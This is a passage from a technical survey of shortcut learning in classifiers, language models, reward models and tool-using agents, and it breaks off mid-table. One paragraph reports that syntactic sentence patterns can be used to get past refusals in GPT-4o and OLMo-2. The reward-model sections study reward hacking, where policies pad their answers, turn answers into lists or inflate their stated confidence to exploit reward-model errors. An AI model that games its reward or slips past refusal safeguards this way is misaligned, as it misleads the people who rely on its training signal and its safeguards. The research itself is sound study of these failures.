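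Ablating the selected heads did not make the answers fairer either. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of unfair answers rose from 76.2 to 77.5 percent with one selection of heads and to 87.3 percent with another. When Alam instead ablated heads that scored high only on fair answers, the model chose a group in some questions it had previously declined to answer. The procedure could therefore find heads that affected fairness, so a failure to detect effects does not fully explain the lack of improvement.

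Two further results show that ablations can mislead. Alam also switched off random sets of heads from the same layers, and the share of unfair answers ranged from 64 to 100 percent, so a comparison with a single random set would mean very little. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off one selection of heads appeared to reduce unfair answers by 12.7 points, but the ablation had damaged the model, and 31 percent of its answers could no longer be classified. Alam recommends comparing against at least ten random sets, checking for broken output, and running experiments that separate the property from whatever occurs with it. The study was small, with 60 questions for selecting heads and two compressed models.

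Ablating heads that respond to a cue can also have no effect specific to that cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, switched off three suspected heads in a chest X-ray classifier, one of which focused on text in the corners of the images. The classifier's answers changed no more often on images where that head had focused on the text than on the rest, possibly because other components carried the same information.

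The actor-name experiment answers much of Alam's objection. Its paired reviews differ only in the name, and accuracy on the original names stayed steady, which rules out general damage to the model. But Eshuijs and colleagues didn't compare the Label Heads with random heads from the same layers, so part of the change could come from weakening the last layers in general. For most real cues, researchers would also have to build pairs that differ only in the cue, as Schuster and colleagues did for FEVER.

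## Large language models: which shortcuts remain and what reduces them

Most of the classifiers described so far learned their shortcuts while fine-tuning on one dataset. Current language models are much larger, and most have had instruction tuning, which is further training on written instructions for many tasks. They can do a new task from a prompt, with or without a few solved examples. Early tests suggested that these models still used shortcuts. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put cues in prompts and found that models used them to answer, and that larger models did so more than smaller ones. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, objected that those cues were simple letters and signs and that the only models tested were GPT-2 and OPT. They tested newer models with Shortcut Suite, a collection of NLI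 tests for six shortcuts. Without solved examples, GPT-4 labelled 85.6 percent of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly, but only 54.3 percent when each hypothesis ended in an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red".

Yuan and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, but their scores don't show this consistently. The clearest support for their conclusion comes from the Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters, given three solved examples in the prompt. On HANS, it was right at least 99 percent of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis and less than 4 percent when it did not. The version with 7 billion parameters got 33 to 75 percent of the non-entailed pairs right, depending on the heuristic. However, it was right on only 40 percent of ordinary MNLI pairs, so it may just have answered more erratically. GPT-4 got 71 to 99 percent of the non-entailed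 pairs right. When the prompt and its examples included step-by-step reasoning, the larger Llama 2 model got 38 to 66 percent of them right.

One possible explanation for the effect of size, reported in the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including any cue those examples contain. This fits planted cues better than it fits Llama 2's answers on HANS, since three random MNLI pairs can hardly have taught the model the overlap heuristic.

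### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

The grammar of an instruction can also be a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur often in training data. If one subject area mostly uses the same few templates, a model can learn to treat them as a sign of the subject. For example, if most geography questions in the training data look like "Where is Paris located?", the model might answer with the name of a country when a question has the same pattern but a different meaning.

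The researchers studied this in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using a synthetic training set. The correlation between syntax and subject area lowered performance on questions about entities. Their summary gives a mean of 0.51 ± 0.06, which could be either the remaining performance or the size of the drop. They also designed a test for trained models and used it on part of FlanV2, a collection of instructions. They found the effect in OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o, so it is not limited to small models or synthetic training data.

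The same correlations can be used to get around refusals in OLMo-2-7B Instruct and GPT-4o, plausibly because refusals depend partly on the sentence patterns of typical harmful requests, so the same request in another pattern may not trigger one. Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax within each subject area. This form of balancing should be easier than balancing most cues, because a program that tags parts of speech can find the templates automatically.

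### Several cues in one example

Most challenge sets test one cue at a time, but real text often contains several. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MB-Ben, an NLI benchmark in which each pair contains up to five cues that all favour entailment.

The first experiment tested which known cues still affect GPT-5.1. For most cues, it used 3,000 MNLI pairs that contained the cue, a third with each label, and counted the model's answers. When word overlap was above 80 percent, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 43.1 percent of the pairs and "neutral" for 21.4 percent. When overlap was below 20 percent, "neutral" rose to 37.2 percent. GPT-5.1 therefore still leans in the direction the cue suggests, though much less than BERT did on HANS.

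The five cues in MB-Ben are high word overlap, high similarity in meaning, a hypothesis much shorter than the premise, a speculative word such as "might", and the pronoun "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. In one entailed pair, the premise is that Morgan, a plumber, builds furniture from recycled wood to decorate the home and save money, and the hypothesis is that he "might build furniture" for those purposes. The researchers filled templates with verb phrases from GPT-4o, and three of the researchers checked the phrases by hand. This produced 6,000 pairs, split equally among the three labels. A second set of the same size has three of the five cues in each pair. The table gives accuracy for models prompted without solved examples or explicit reasoning.

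| Model | MNLI | HANS | MB-Ben, three cues | MB-Ben, five cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 68.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 65.5% | 49.6% | 34.2% |

The larger models generally did better, but all three lost accuracy as the number of cues grew, and Llama ended close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. The comparison between three and five cues is the most reliable, because HANS, which stands in for a single cue, has only two labels and uses different sentences.

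Sun and colleagues then tested whether models do better when they reason at length before answering. The table includes one model released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Three cues, no reasoning | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, no reasoning | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
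| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17 points with three cues but by only 1.3 points with five. The researchers conclude that neither larger models nor longer reasoning is an efficient solution, given the extra computation.

However, some of the errors with five cues may come from the labels. In the neutral pairs, the premise names someone with a unisex name and a mostly male occupation without giving the person's gender, and the hypothesis begins with "He". The official label is neutral because the person could be a woman. An ordinary reader would probably take "He" to mean the one person just mentioned and answer "entailment". A model that read every neutral pair this way and made no other mistakes would score 66.7 percent. All four models scored lower and also made many errors on contradictions, so the ambiguity can't explain all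 the errors, but it could explain a large part of them, and also why reasoning helped so little. A test with human readers, like the one McCoy and colleagues ran for HANS, would help settle this.

Solved examples helped here, unlike in some of the tests on older models. With three MNLI examples in the prompt, accuracy on five cues rose from 46.7 to 59.6 percent for Gemma, from 53.2 to 56.9 for Qwen and from 34.2 to 39.7 for Llama. For Gemma and Qwen, these gains were larger than those from any of four existing debiasing methods used without examples. One of those methods, UniBias, removes biased attention heads and parts of the MLPs. It raised Llama's accuracy to 38.2 percent but barely changed the accuracy of the two larger models.

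Cues can also work against each other. In SNLI, high similarity in meaning favours entailment, while low word overlap favours neutral. Gemma scored 74.3 percent on pairs with both cues, and 73.6 and 71.5 percent on pairs with only one. These differences are small, but they suggest that the harm depends on whether the cues agree as well as on how many there are.

### Averaging over edited inputs

Retraining a large model is expensive, and many users have no access to its weights. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, remove a known cue when the model is already in use. Their method, CTTA, has three steps:

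1. An editor makes one copy of the input for each possible value of the cue and leaves everything else the same. For a biography, this means one copy about a man and one about a woman.
2. The model predicts the label for each copy.
3. CTTA takes a weighted average of the predictions.

As in the derivation of PoE, let c be the cue and r the rest of the input. With m(x_c) for the model's probability of a label on the copy with cue value c, the prediction is

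f(x) = Σ_c w_c · m(x_c)

where the weights w_c add up to one. If they don't depend on the cue in the original input, the prediction doesn't either, because both versions of a biography produce the same two copies.

The best weights are w_c = P(c | r) in the training data, which is how often each cue value occurred with this kind of content. With these weights, if m(x_c) matches P(y | r, c), the sum is P(y | r), the best prediction that ignores the cue. But in general the trained model and unlabelled test data do not determine these weights. An invented example shows why. The task is to tell paralegals from attorneys, and the model has learned that women are more often paralegals.

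| | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|
| Women among paralegals | 75% | 90% |
| Women among attorneys | 25% | 50% |
| Probability of "paralegal", copy about a woman | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "paralegal", copy about a man | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best weight on the copy about a woman | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| Probability of "paralegal" without the cue | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Either training set could produce the same predictions on the two copies, but the two sets require different weights and lead to different answers. The proportion of women in the test data doesn't help either, because the method is meant for cases where the link between cue and label has changed.

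Matton and colleagues therefore estimate the weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each copy's text. If biographies with this content were more often about women in the training data, the model should assign a higher probability to the copy about a woman. In the example, probabilities in a ratio of 5 to 3 would give the weights for training set A. This works only if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the copies differ in probability only because of the cue. An editor that produces clumsier sentences for one gender would distort the weights.

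The alternative is to give every copy the same weight. The researchers assume, as in PoE, that the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. For two labels, each value of the cue then shifts the model's log-odds by a constant:

log-odds of m(x_c) = log-odds of P(y = 1 | r) + λ(c)

Here λ(c) is the logarithm of P(c | y = 1)/P(c | y = 0). Because the shift is the same for every input, any fixed weights rank the inputs in the same order as the best prediction, but they can give wrong probabilities. In the example, equal weights give 0.70 instead of 0.75 or 0.83. These errors matter little for choosing the most suspicious cases from a list, but they matter if a decision depends on the exact probability.

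Select-CTTA chooses between the estimated weights and equal ones. It uses the estimated weights only if a batch of unlabelled examples passes three checks:

- **Strength:** Changing the cue must shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. Otherwise all weights give nearly the same answer and there is little to gain from estimating them.
- **Collapse:** The typical example must not have more than 80 percent of its weight on the same cue value. Such lopsided weights may mean that one kind of edit simply produces more natural text.
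- **Alignment:** If the model associates women with paralegals, the copy about a woman should get more weight when the rest of the biography also suggests a paralegal. The rank correlation between the two must be at least 0.5.

The researchers set these thresholds before running the checks. They tested Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B) on the occupation task and on a second task, in which the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The cue in the second task was a sentence giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the fine-tuning data, 95 percent of incorrect solutions and 5 percent of correct ones came with that sentence. The test reversed these proportions.

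The table gives the average AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near zero means the ranking is almost completely backwards.

| Task and fine-tuning | Plain model | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Select-CTTA | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, on all tokens | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
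| Maths, on answers only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, none | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, on all tokens | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, on answers only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, none | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.792 | – |

The maths score without fine-tuning is the most relevant to whether instruction tuning solved the problem. These models had not seen the researchers' biased data, yet they followed the user's opinion so closely that their ranking was almost backwards. Averaging corrected this, but the AUROC was still low, at about 0.61, because the models judged the mathematics poorly even when the opinion no longer affected their answers.

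The estimated weights did better than equal weights when fine-tuning covered all tokens, because the model then also learned which texts were common in the training data. They did worse when fine-tuning covered only the answers, and Select-CTTA used equal weights instead. Without fine-tuning, Select-CTTA used equal weights in every case. On maths, this lowered AUROC slightly but reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.364 to 0.152.

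The occupation results may be somewhat optimistic because the test included only paralegal biographies that the editor, Claude Opus, could rewrite for both genders and without any gender. A user would have to deal with the texts on which the editor fails. Estimating the weights also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Editing the input or training against a biased model

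CTTA and PoE are both meant to give the prediction from r alone, PoE through training and CTTA at inference. PoE needs labelled data and access to the weights, but afterwards the main model runs only once per input. CTTA needs neither, but it has to edit every input and run the model once for each value of the cue.

If the edits are perfect and the weights are independent of the original cue, CTTA's answer cannot depend on that cue. PoE doesn't guarantee this and can over-correct. But CTTA's averaging doesn't change what the model has learned. If a model has learned only the cue, every input produces the same set of predictions, so the average is useless. PoE can make a model learn from exceptions to the cue, as long as the training data contains some.

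The choice also depends on the cue. An editor can change an opinion or a gender without changing the correct label, but adding or removing "not" often changes it. Changing word overlap would require rewording whole sentences, which might change their meaning. PoE is easier to apply to these two cues because it needs only a model that detects them. Matton and colleagues did not include such an ensemble among their baselines, so there is no direct comparison of accuracy.

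Editing the training data instead of the test inputs can also reduce shortcut learning. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) first use an automatic method to find cues in a fine-tuned model. A language model then rewrites training examples until each value of a cue is about equally common with every label, and they fine-tune again on the rewritten data. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 69.4 to 72.3 percent on HANS and from 62.2 to 65.3 percent on PAWS, but lowered it by 0.5 points on MNLI. Gemma 2 9B, trained on the data Llama had rewritten, improved from 65.5 to 67.0 percent on HANS.

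These gains are modest. Before debiasing, both models scored only 5 to 9 points above the 60.2 percent that Wang and colleagues report for BERT-base, even though they are more than 70 times its size. One reason may be that the larger models trained on only 10,000 MNLI examples, which would contain few exceptions to the overlap heuristic.

### Trimming the fine-tuning update

Like switching off attention heads, the spectral compression method in *Shortcuts in the Tail* changes a model after training. It keeps only the largest components of each weight matrix's fine-tuning update, and needs no labels or further training. The components are the terms of this sum:

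ΔW = W_after − W_before = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each component responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and writes to one output direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B on MNLI, FEVER, QQP and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of social groups correlate with toxicity. The measure was the gap in accuracy between examples that follow the cue and examples that go against it. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, keeping the largest 5 to 20 percent of components reduced this gap by 23 to 68 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The reduction on CivilComments is up to five times according to the abstract, but a cut of 68 percent leaves about a third of the gap, which is closer to three times.

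Keeping the smallest components or a random selection worked less well on CivilComments, so it matters which components are kept. However, the results don't establish that the shortcut is mainly in the small components, because removing most of an update also moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, when it may have relied less on the cue. *Shortcuts in the Tail* acknowledges that both effects may contribute. The reported figures also use the setting that scored best in the evaluation for each model and dataset, so a user who had to choose the setting in advance should expect worse results.

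### Predicting when mitigation will help

Since every remedy has a cost, it would be useful to know which cues need one. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a measure for this. At each layer, a simple linear classifier (a probe) learns to predict the label from the model's internal vectors, and another learns to predict the cue. Each probe has a vector of coefficients, and the measure is the absolute cosine similarity between the two:

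entanglement = |w_label · w_cue| / (‖w_label‖ ‖w_cue‖)

A value near zero means the model represents the cue separately from the label. A high value means it represents both in the same direction, so the cue is more likely to affect the answer. Singh adds a penalty to the training loss to reduce this entanglement.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with three cues: capital letters for negative film reviews, a speaker label before each review, and word overlap in MNLI. In training, 99 percent of the examples followed the cue. The table gives accuracy on test data where the cue was absent or balanced.

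| Cue | Llama, plain | Llama, with penalty | Gemma, plain | Gemma, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 69.6% | 79.6% | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker label | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.3% | 91.3% |

With plain training, the final entanglement was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma when the cue was capital letters, but below 0.01 for both when it was the speaker label. Probes could still detect the speaker label almost perfectly, so a cue can be present in a model's vectors without having much influence on its answers. JTT, which gives more weight to a first model's errors, helped little with capital letters. Llama made only 7 errors in 10,000 training examples, which left almost nothing to reweight.

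This is weak evidence that the measure can predict where mitigation will help. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which is an unlikely coincidence across two models and two cues. The plots meant to show repeated runs are titled "illustrative", so it is unclear how much the results vary. The training curves also separate the cues less well than the final values do. For Llama, entanglement was roughly 0.10 to 0.15 both with word overlap, where the penalty helped, and with the speaker label, where it did not.

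## Reward models and agents that learn the wrong cue

After instruction tuning, developers often train a language model further on scores from a second model, called a reward model. A shortcut in the reward model can then affect everything the language model writes. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r, which should be higher for better answers. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the one that people preferred. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

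P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Training minimizes −log P for the preferred answer, so the reward model is a classifier with two labels.

The language model, now called the policy, then generates answers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the early studies mostly used an algorithm called PPO. A simpler option, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

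Shortcuts can do more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because the policy is optimized to find answers that score well. If the reward model scores longer answers higher just for their length, the policy learns to write longer answers, eventually much longer than those in the preference data. Getting a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors is called reward hacking.

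### Longer answers, higher scores

Length is the best-known spurious cue in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured its effect with 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains synthetic preferences about conversations.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
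|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

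To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the scores before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained within groups. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, possibly because the answers there were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as those trained with a learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but such a preference can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56 percent of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won 48 percent with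 an average of 141 tokens. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text.

The reward models relied on length far more than the preference data justified, although a longer answer may contain more useful information. Singhal and colleagues tracked the training examples and found that the models' confidence remained low on most pairs. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. This resembles the earlier experiments in which networks relied too much on the more available feature.

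Balancing the preference data by length had mixed results. On Stack, it removed nearly all the correlation between length and reward. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens) yet beat the ordinary PPO policy 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

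### A product of experts for reward models

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a product of experts instead of changing the data. The main expert is an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters that receives the prompt and answer unchanged. The bias-only expert has 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate. It receives the same text with random noise added to the token vectors, which is meant to obscure the meaning but leaves the number of tokens intact. It is not explicitly trained to measure length.

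If each expert gives a Bradley-Terry probability, multiplying the two and rescaling them gives

P̂(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias)

where Δ is an expert's score for A minus its score for B. As with the logits in NLI, multiplying the probabilities adds the scores, and the main expert learns mostly from pairs in which the cue, here length, gives the wrong answer.

The formula printed in the paper differs slightly. It adds the logarithms of the two scores and then applies a softmax, but scores can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. It is therefore unclear exactly how the researchers combined the scores. They trained both experts together and discarded the bias-only expert before PPO, so the policy received only the main expert's scores.

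The product-of-experts (PoE) reward model reduced the length bias without removing it. PPO increased the Alpaca model's average answer length by 34 percent with an ordinary reward model and by 14 percent with the PoE version. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. Human judges gave the PoE policy 57.5 percent of the points against the ordinary PPO policy, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 gave it 59.6 percent.

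The bias-only expert also probably learned more than length. A policy trained on its scores alone wrote answers almost as long as those of the ordinary PPO policy, so the expert had probably learned to favour length. But at every model size tested, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, its accuracy on human preferences was within one point of the main expert's. Either the bias-only expert had learned much of what makes an answer good, or the main expert had learned little beyond simple cues. In the first case, PoE would discount useful evidence, as it did in NLI when the weak model was too strong. Shen and colleagues didn't test an expert that received only the answer's length, which would have been a useful comparison.

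### Why averaging keeps a shared cue

A more common kind of ensemble averages the scores of several ordinary reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pre-training T5 models with five random seeds and fine-tuning each resulting model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but their scores often differed on the answers that a policy produced after optimization.

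Averaging helped most when the ensemble's members came from different pre-training runs. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, the win rate against the starting model was 85.3 percent with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five from the same pre-training run, and 90 percent with five from different runs. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the members' errors.

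Some reward hacks persisted because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. Summaries doubled in length after reinforcement learning with an ensemble. In a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent. Lists made up only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so counting them would not have revealed this cue. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement between members, but this has no effect when all members make the same mistake. *SteerRM* (2026) finds that internal features for formatting transfer well from one reward model to another, which may explain why members agree.

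An invented example shows how averaging differs from training with a bias-only expert. Two reward models both add 2 points for a long answer. Model 1 also scores an off-topic answer 3 points too high, while model 2 scores it 3 points too low.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average of both | Length expert | Main expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
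| Correct but padded | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Averaging cancels the two models' errors about the off-topic answer, but the padded answer still scores highest because both models gave it the same bonus. The last two columns show the result of training model 1 with a length expert instead. The two experts' scores must add up to model 1's old scores, so once the length expert supplies the bonus, the main expert ranks the concise answer above the padded one. But the main expert still has model 1's error about the off-topic answer, which now scores highest.

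The two kinds of ensemble therefore correct different errors, and one could average several main experts, each trained with a bias-only expert. The example also assumes that the length expert gives exactly the right bonus. If it gave 0.5 points, the main expert would score the padded answer at 2.5, still above the concise one. A length expert would not correct a bias toward lists unless it had also learned to favour them.

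### Length and format in newer reward models

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or verbose. An older model performed at chance when the correct answer was concise but did well when it was verbose. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can introduce the opposite bias. This is over-correction, as in the debiased NLI models.

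A reward model can learn a strong preference for formatting even when very little of its training data is biased. In an experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a bold answer was labeled better than an identical plain one in 0.7 percent of the training pairs, and a list was labeled better in 1.4 percent. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred the bold version in 89.0 percent of comparisons and the list in 92.5 percent. The paper's debiasing method brought both figures close to 50 percent. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also considers paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. Ravuru and Srivastava found spurious cues in preference data automatically.

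Two of the recent methods edit a finished reward model instead of training a new one. Fein and colleagues subtract the average internal vector of concise answers from that of verbose answers and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p, which they remove from each answer's vector h before the model computes its score:

h′ = h − (pᵀh)p

The edit reduced the gap between concise and verbose answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. It also reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty. A single direction wasn't enough for sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts.

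In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the last layer, which turns h into a score. They prepare one edit for each of several attributes, such as length and confidence, then choose which to apply to a new dataset by how strongly each attribute affects its scores, which requires no preference labels for the new data. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on RM-Bench-Hard and from about 33 to 51 percent on a test in which style conflicts with human preference. Guessing would give 50 percent, so even the edited models did little better than chance on the second test. A model that penalised the favoured style could also score well on that test, though Liu and colleagues limited this risk by capping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.

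Removing one cue can also lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels. One likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, and reward models already tend to give confident answers higher scores.

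Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that leads the policy to exploit a different cue. The difference appears only in the answers that the policy writes after optimization. None of the 30 published studies of bias mitigation they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out this substitution. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the policies' answers as well as their correctness. They demonstrated the substitution with a length penalty, not with PoE, but a bias-only expert that captured only length would also leave other cues available.

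### Agents that call a tool because of a cue

Reinforcement learning can also produce a shortcut when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied this in an agent, a language model that can take actions such as searching the web or running Python code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is. In each experiment, they added a cue to every question of one type. The cues for factual questions were a label that looked like a web index entry, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

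They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. Searching doesn't help with these problems, so any increase in searches must come from the cue. The test used DeepMath problems, which come from the same source as the training problems, and GSM8K, a separate set of school mathematics questions. The table shows how often the agent searched.

| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue |
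|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

Measuring only accuracy can miss this behaviour. On GSM8K, the web index label increased searches by 39 points but only lowered accuracy from 84.4 to 83.0 percent, because an agent can ignore a useless search result and still solve the problem.

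The effect also depended on how reliable the cue was in training. With the answer tags as the cue, searches on DeepMath increased by 21.7 points when the tags always accompanied a factual question in training, by 11.7 points when they did so 80 percent of the time, and not at all at 70 percent. Yang and colleagues ran each condition with only one random seed, so the apparent threshold may be due to chance.

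Cues for Python had little effect. When the researchers added code-like labels to the mathematics problems in training, the same labels raised Python use on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and agents trained without a cue showed similar increases. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent learning to use search well but not Python. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like labels on the factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

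They conclude that agents may become more vulnerable to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. That is plausible, since an agent can't link a cue to a habit it hasn't formed. However, the comparison involves only two tools, which differ in many ways besides how well the agent learned them. Training one agent to different levels of skill with the same tool would be a better test.

To reduce the effect, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls:

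reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, uses the question and the tool call to judge whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. The penalty therefore applies to the decision to use a tool, and nobody has to identify the cue in advance. With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3 percent of the mathematics problems, with or without the cue. On GSM8K problems with the cue, accuracy rose to about 92 percent, up from a range of 81.6 to 86.4 percent.

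Yang and colleagues report results with this reward only for mathematics, where search is never needed. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would have avoided unnecessary searches just as well, so the reward still needs to be tested on factual questions, where the agent should search.

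## What a gain on a challenge set measures

Researchers have judged most of these debiasing methods by their scores on challenge sets, and in NLI that usually means HANS. Half of its pairs are entailed and half are not, so the overall score is the average of two accuracies:

HANS score = (E + N) / 2

Here E is the accuracy on entailed pairs and N is the accuracy on the rest. A model that always answers "entailment" has E = 100 and N = 0, and scores 50 percent. If it switched some of its answers at random, N would rise by as much as E fell, and the score would stay at 50.

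A general shift towards "non-entailment" can raise the score, however, because the answers that change first are the ones the model was least sure of. Suppose a model's log-odds for entailment average 3 on entailed pairs and 2 on the others, with a normal spread of 1 around each average. It answers "entailment" whenever the log-odds are positive, so E is 99.9 percent, N is 2.3 percent and the score is 51.1 percent. Subtracting 2.5 from the log-odds of every pair changes E, N and the score to 69.1 percent. The score rises by 18 points, although the model tells the two kinds of pair apart no better than before.

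Subset scores help to distinguish a real improvement from this lean toward predicting non-entailment. A model that has stopped relying on word overlap should gain on non-entailed pairs and lose little on entailed ones. Ravuru and Srivastava give subset scores for several methods, averaged over three training runs. The six subsets of HANS are equal in size, so the accuracy on entailed pairs can be calculated from the other columns.

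| Model | Non-entailed, lexical overlap | Non-entailed, subsequence | Non-entailed, constituent | Entailed (calculated) | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 99.4% | 52.4% |
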